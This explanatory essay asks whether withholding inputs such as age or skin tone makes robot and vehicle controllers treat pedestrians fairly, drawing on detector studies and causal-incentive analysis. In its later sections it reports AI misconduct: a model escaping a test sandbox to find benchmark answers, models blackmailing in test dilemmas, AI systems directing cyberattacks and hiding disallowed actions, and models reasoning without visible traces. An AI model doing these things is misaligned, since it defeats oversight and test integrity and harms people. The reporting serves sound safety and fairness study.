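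Making the list independent of age could do harm. On average, the eight detectors found 56 percent of children and 76 percent of adults, so the presence of an entry gives some information about age. A component that could only edit the finished list would have to delete about a quarter of the detected adults to make the two rates equal, which would put more people in danger. Removing age from the backbone's features before detection might also make children harder to detect, because their proportions may help the detector recognise them as people.

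Lowering the camera's resolution to protect privacy could widen the gap too. If the camera kept only every fourth pixel in each direction, the child at 20 metres would be 16 pixels tall and the adult 25.

The more promising remedies address the causes directly. Engineers can use sharper cameras, train on more pictures of children and partly hidden people, or accept boxes with lower confidence scores. The last costs nothing to install but produces more false alarms and therefore more needless braking. Li and colleagues also suggest brightening dark pictures before detection, though they did not test this. All these remedies can improve the detection of children without giving the controller anyone's age.

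### Keeping test labels away from the controller

Nobody could have measured the gap for children without knowing which pedestrians were children, so a company that refuses to record age anywhere will find it hard to discover that its robots miss children. But a company can keep age labels for testing without giving them to the controller.

Suppose the delivery company saves a sample of street pictures, together with the boxes that its finished detector drew. In a separate system, trained staff draw their own boxes and mark each person as a child or an adult, without seeing the detector's results. A program matches the two sets of boxes by overlap and calculates a miss rate for each group. The engineers receive only those rates and the number of people in each group. The staff add the labels after the detector has run, so the labels cannot affect what it found, and the robot's software needs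 no age field.

The results can still influence later versions of the detector. If engineers use them to choose among eight detectors, the choice passes on at most three bits of information about the labels. Wilson and colleagues used the labels more directly in their retraining experiment, by giving darker-skinned examples more weight. That method does not reward the detector for predicting skin tone, and the finished detector does not receive the labels as inputs. Training the detector to output skin tone as an extra task would reward it for making that attribute readable, which could create the kind of surplus feature the company wants to avoid. Even without such a reward, engineers should probe the retrained detector for skin tone.

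The company should store the test labels apart from the robots' normal data, under the same access and storage limits that the law sets for sensitive data used to find bias. Xiang and colleagues, for example, collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight to check how varied their participants were, but published only summary statistics on it. Participants can also withdraw their pictures later and keep their payment.

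Reliable demographic labels are hard to obtain. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, two people who labelled race or ethnicity from pictures agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Automatic gender labels became unreliable when either side of a person's bounding box was under 30 pixels. Tests that depend on visible characteristics therefore tend to leave out distant pedestrians, who are among the hardest to detect.

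Asking people about themselves avoids this guesswork but costs more. Xiang and colleagues paid data suppliers nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept about a third of them. They also had around $450,000 in other fixed costs. For age, the delivery company could instead use a simulator, or ask parents to let their children take part in tests on a closed track.

As detectors become more accurate, testing for differences in whom they miss will require more labels. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of adults and 7 percent of children. A test needs about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is nearly four times as many children as Li and colleagues had. It also assumes that each picture is independent, so a hundred frames of one child would provide much less evidence than pictures of a hundred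 children.

### From research detectors to vehicles on the road

These studies tested detectors on single pictures, not the complete perception systems in commercial vehicles. Brandão notes that a car sees the same pedestrian repeatedly as it approaches. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a child in 44 percent of pictures would miss the child in ten consecutive pictures only about once in 3,700 attempts. The real risk is probably much higher, because consecutive pictures are very similar and a child behind a parked car may stay hidden in all ten.

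Even a temporary miss can matter. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers more than 8 metres in a second. If its system detects children a second later than adults, the car may not have enough room to stop for a child.

Many driverless vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Neither needs daylight or records skin colour, so detection gaps caused by dark camera images should matter less. But a child is a smaller target for these sensors too. Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so fewer of them hit a child than an adult in the same place. Brandão warns that lidar data could also contain too few examples of some groups.

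Extra sensors do not guarantee a correct response either. In 2018 an Uber test car with lidar, radar and cameras killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the account that Pathiraja and colleagues cite, its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and each label changed the path it predicted for her. A study that counts only missing bounding boxes would not record this kind of failure, because the system detected something in the road but misinterpreted it.

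The miss rates from research detectors therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a commercial car fails to detect a child. The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults is more likely to carry over, because children are smaller and less common in street data whichever sensors a company uses. There is much less reason to expect commercial cars to miss people of one skin tone more often than another, since even the research results conflict.

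A more relevant test would use all the vehicle's sensors and record its distance from each pedestrian when it first tracks them and reliably predicts their path. Testers could compare children with adults at the same speed, in the same light and behind the same obstacles, then check whether the vehicle had enough distance left to stop.

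## Whether withholding inputs makes a controller behave as intended

Suppose the delivery company wants to be sure that its robots stop as readily for Black pedestrians as for white ones. If a robot stops about 90 percent of the time, the company needs roughly 7,000 encounters with each group to measure the difference to within one percentage point, and it has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the controller. Restricting the controller's inputs allows a check that stays valid after retraining, because if the inputs carry no information about skin tone, the data-processing inequality implies that no controller using them can respond to it.

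### A limit that holds for any controller

An auditor can check this by examining Z, everything the controller receives, without understanding the network behind it.

Real inputs are rarely identical across groups, but a weaker version of the guarantee still holds. Suppose the two groups are equally common, and the best possible method of guessing a person's group from Z is right with probability q. Then the rate of any action can differ between the groups by at most 2q − 1. If a robot's stopping rates differed by more than that, guessing a person's group from whether the robot stopped would be right with probability greater than q, which is impossible. The limit is 10 percentage points when q is 55 percent and 90 when q is 95 percent.

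The company can estimate q fairly well for a few coarse fields if it has enough labelled examples. It cannot do this for an embedding, because a probe's accuracy shows only that q is at least that high. The argument also assumes that Z includes everything the controller can find out, and that ignoring the attribute is the right way to treat people.

### Bias that moves to a proxy

A controller that learns from biased decisions can reproduce part of the bias through a permitted feature. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model learns to score job applications from human reviewers. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four in five mathematicians are men, and four in five statisticians are women.

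The model's only input is the degree, so its best prediction is the average score for that degree, which is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. It has learned to give lower scores to people who studied statistics, including men. A robot that learns from biased drivers could likewise use location as a proxy for race and stop less readily on streets where more Black pedestrians cross.

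Defenders of input restriction can point out that the average gap between men and women has shrunk from 2 points to 0.72. Engineers can reduce it further by withholding or coarsening the proxy. They may also accept some indirect effects. For example, a robot that waits longer for slow walkers will wait longer for older people, and few people would object to that.

### When a controller gains from an attribute

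Withholding an input leaves the controller's objective unchanged, so the controller may still score better if it can infer the missing attribute. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark a decision and the score it is meant to maximise. A small diagram for the delivery robot has two chains:

age → height → speed → score

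age → stepping out → score

The controller sets the robot's speed, and collisions and delays lower the score. The arrow from height to speed means that the controller receives the pedestrian's height before it sets the speed. Its inputs do not include the pedestrian's age or whether the pedestrian will step out.

Engineers first check whether each input helps predict the score, given the decision and the controller's other inputs. Height does, because it is a clue to age, and age affects who steps out. Shirt colour would not, so they delete any arrow from shirt colour to the decision. They then look for a path of arrows from age to speed. If one remains, as it does here through height, the diagram allows a response incentive. Under a response incentive, every optimal controller would act differently in some situation if the person's age were different.

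If the engineers withhold height, the path disappears and the controller can no longer respond to age. But age still has value of information, meaning the controller could score better if it received age as an input. In another of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades. While the model receives the school, adding race as an input would not improve its predictions. Withholding the school stops the predictions from responding to race, but adding race could then improve them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed using such diagrams to find the information that needs extra protection.

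The diagrams also show how changing the score could help. Suppose skin tone is unrelated to who steps out. A controller scored on collisions and delays then gains nothing from using skin tone. If the engineers instead score it on how closely it copies drivers who respond to skin tone, they add the chain skin tone → driver's action → score, which makes skin tone and its proxies useful. Scoring the controller on collisions and delays again would remove that reason to use any of them, whereas withholding skin tone alone would still leave a reason to use the proxies.

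This analysis identifies which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and engineers have to know the causal graph to use it. It also covers only a single decision by an optimal controller. A trained network may use an input that an optimal controller could ignore, as the controller that copied the brake light did.

### Memory, tools and questions

A controller with memory can collect more information than any single message contains. Suppose there are equal numbers of children and adults, and the best possible classifier can tell them apart with 60 percent accuracy from one glimpse of a pedestrian's movements. If the controller uses only that glimpse, the robot's stopping rates for the two groups can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If it remembers 25 independent glimpses, the best accuracy rises to 85 percent and the stopping rates can differ by up to 69 points. The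 company therefore has to test everything the controller remembers together, rather than each message separately.

A controller can also act to get information that was withheld from it. A robot might edge forward to see how quickly someone steps back. A planner built on a language model might search stored footage, or ask a remote operator whether there is a child ahead. Training that rewards better decisions could be enough to teach a controller to seek this information, even if it has no plan to defeat the restriction.

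At least one language model has gone further to get information that its testers withheld. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping an isolated test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

A defender could reply that this was a failure of containment, and that a simple controller cannot escape. A braking controller that receives seven numbers and can only set a speed cannot search the web or send a question. Engineers can also withhold any tool an agent does not need. But general agents are useful largely because of their tools, and each new tool is another channel to check.

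### What removing a feature costs

Removing a feature can lower accuracy even if the remaining features contain all the same information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for models with too little training data to determine their weights. In one example, the true rule is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

and a spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

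Many sets of weights fit this example, and training yields the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, the model predicts 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The model with s is exactly right if α is 2, but its error is twice that of the model without s if α is −2. Removing s can therefore help people in one group and hurt those in another, depending on how the features vary in each.

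Khani and Liang then trained a network on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label for whether the person wore earrings, which often go with lipstick.

| People in the picture | Share of pictures | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
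| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the label lowered average accuracy by one point. Accuracy fell for people for whom the shortcut had worked, but rose for the two groups for whom it had failed, by almost 26 points in one of them. For a company that cares most about the worst-served group, this is a reason to remove the feature, despite the paper's title. However, the photographs still showed the earrings, so the experiment is like deleting a "child" field while leaving the controller an embedding of the child.

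Self-training recovered most of the average loss. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings label to predict lipstick for 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the label on those predictions. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the loss from removing a spurious feature shrank as they added training data. A driving company with millions of recorded encounters might therefore lose little by withholding an input, although it would still have few examples of rare situations.

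Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang withheld a label for hair colour but kept the one for earrings, accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick fell from 37.0 to 33.3 percent. Engineers who remove height from the delivery robot's inputs should therefore retest how much the controller relies on walking speed.

The drawbacks were more serious in a test on detecting abusive Wikipedia comments, where Khani and Liang replaced words such as "gay", "black" and "Chinese" with a blank marker. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 on abusive ones, so the model missed many more comments that might have been attacks on gay people. Part of that fall may not be a real loss, because the human raters were also biased and had labelled the statement that a user is gay as abusive. The change did make the model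 treat the groups more alike. Among abusive comments, the largest difference in accuracy between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points.

### When ignoring a group makes treatment less equal

Fairness researchers call the practice of withholding group membership "fairness through unawareness". Ashurst and colleagues show that it can create a gap that was not in the training labels. They define the introduced gap as

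|E(Ŷ|a₁) − E(Ŷ|a₀)| − |E(Y|a₁) − E(Y|a₀)|

where Y is the label, Ŷ is the prediction, and a₁ and a₀ are the two groups. A positive value means that the groups differ more in the predictions than in the labels.

Their example is a music course with equal numbers of men and women, half of each with high aptitude. At the end, 95 percent of students with high aptitude and 5 percent of the others pass the final test, so men and women do equally well. A model has to predict the result from an earlier test that is biased against women. All the men with high aptitude pass the earlier test, but only 90 percent of the women with high aptitude do. Among students with low aptitude, 5 percent of both sexes pass it. These assumptions give the following chances of passing the final test:

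| Earlier test | Predicted without sex | Women, predicted with sex | Men, predicted with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Failed | 9.5% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Average | 48.0% for women, 52.0% for men | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Without sex, the model treats a failed test as equally bad news for everyone, although women with high aptitude sometimes fail it and men with high aptitude never do. With sex, it can correct for the test's bias and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works whenever the model minimises squared error or cross-entropy, two common training losses. An optimal model then predicts the average outcome for people with the same inputs. If the group a is one of those inputs,

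E(Ŷ|a) = E( E(Y|inputs) | a ) = E(Y|a)

so each group's average prediction equals its average label.

A robot that uses people's leg movements to predict who will cross could face the same problem. Someone in a wheelchair may not move their legs before crossing, so a controller without information about the wheelchair may predict that the person will stay put. With that information, it can use other cues.

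But the proof guarantees only that the predictions match the labels. If drivers in the recordings stop less readily for one group, a model that receives group membership will reproduce that gap in full. Supplying group membership helps when the labels are fair and the other inputs are biased. Withholding it is usually safer when the labels are biased, though proxies may still carry part of the bias. The company has to find out which parts of its training data are biased before it decides what to withhold.

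Even with fair labels, the result holds only on average. Women who passed the earlier test get a slightly lower prediction when sex is an input. The result also does not cover yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake, because a fixed threshold can turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in treatment. The problem it solves may also be uncommon. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models in which their conditions made an introduced gap possible under these losses, and only 16 percent had one larger than 0.01.

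Engineers can sometimes correct the bias before the information reaches the controller. As with age and predicted motion, the perception module could take the wheelchair into account and pass on only its prediction.

### Training a model not to use what it knows

Developers can also leave an attribute in the input and train the model not to act on it, much as they already train vision-language models to refuse to identify people in photographs. Such training can be more selective than withholding the attribute, which prevents every use of it. In principle, a controller could learn to use age when it chooses a safe speed and ignore age when a collision is unavoidable, which is roughly the distinction German law makes.

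A model that refuses to state someone's race still has access to that information, which may affect its decisions. Refusals are also inconsistent, as InternVL3's answers about race and gender showed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of training carries over to new situations, using older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing wrong, for example by blackmailing someone. It did wrong in 22 percent of cases.

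Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

Another dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the model advised them, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on this data also did better in a broader automated audit, although the examples looked much less like the test. In contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on separate audits. They warn that such training makes remaining problems harder to detect.

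The same could happen with a controller trained on staged crossings with people of different skin tones. It may pass a test on similar crossings and still treat people differently by skin tone elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also found that earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, had not prepared the model to act well when it could use tools. A vision-language model that learned to avoid mentioning race in conversation might still respond to race when it controls a vehicle. These experiments did not involve driving or personal attributes, so they show how such training can fail but don't indicate how often it would fail in a robot.

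Trained models still misbehave. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's explanation is becoming a weaker check on whether an attribute influenced its decision. Researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead, but this gives up the main advantage of input restriction, which is that nobody has to understand the controller.

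Moonshot did something loosely analogous with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by withholding training material rather than inputs. Before releasing the model for anyone to download, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the older K3.

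The removal doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability intact. General programming skill may supply much of what an attacker needs, just as height gives information about age. The comparison between models and controllers is limited, because a model can work out facts missing from its training data, while a controller cannot recover a pedestrian's skin tone from inputs that contain no information about it. Another approach, which Anthropic has studied, confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules that developers can switch off.

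### From braking controllers to general agents

Input restriction works best when engineers can list everything a controller receives and the controller cannot obtain anything else.

| System | What engineers can check | Ways to get more information | What restriction can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking controller with a few named fields and no memory | How well all the fields together reveal the attribute | None | A limit on unequal treatment that holds after retraining |
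| Learned planner that receives an embedding | Whether particular probes can read the attribute | Memory, if it has any | Less information, but no proven limit unless a sensor never records the attribute |
| Vision-language planner with memory | The same, for everything it stores | Earlier scenes, and questions to other components | Protection only while every source is restricted |
| General agent with tools | Each tool and data source, as they change | Searches, people, other software and its own actions | Fewer opportunities, but no dependable limit |

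When engineers withhold a field from the braking controller, the main risks are that other fields act as proxies for it and that the controller loses information it needs. They should test the fields together and measure how the robot treats each group, using labels that the controller never receives. Skin tone is a good candidate for withholding because avoiding a collision does not depend on it. If it is impractical for the robot to slow down for everyone, the controller needs an explicit age field, and training and testing have to ensure that it uses that field properly.

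When a controller receives an embedding, restricting its inputs and changing its training complement each other. Engineers can remove the attributes they know about and stop rewarding the controller for copying biased drivers. They can then change an attribute in test scenes to see whether the controller's action changes. None of these steps guarantees that the controller will behave as intended, but a failure in one might show up in another.

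A general agent needs training and monitoring whatever inputs it starts with, because it may find information that was withheld. The company can still limit what the agent controls. It could let the agent plan routes and answer customers' questions, while a separate braking controller with a few named input fields decides when to stop. The agent might learn that a pedestrian is a child, or learn her skin colour, but it could not pass this to the braking controller unless someone connected the two. It could still affect pedestrians through its choice of route, so the company would have to check which streets it avoids.
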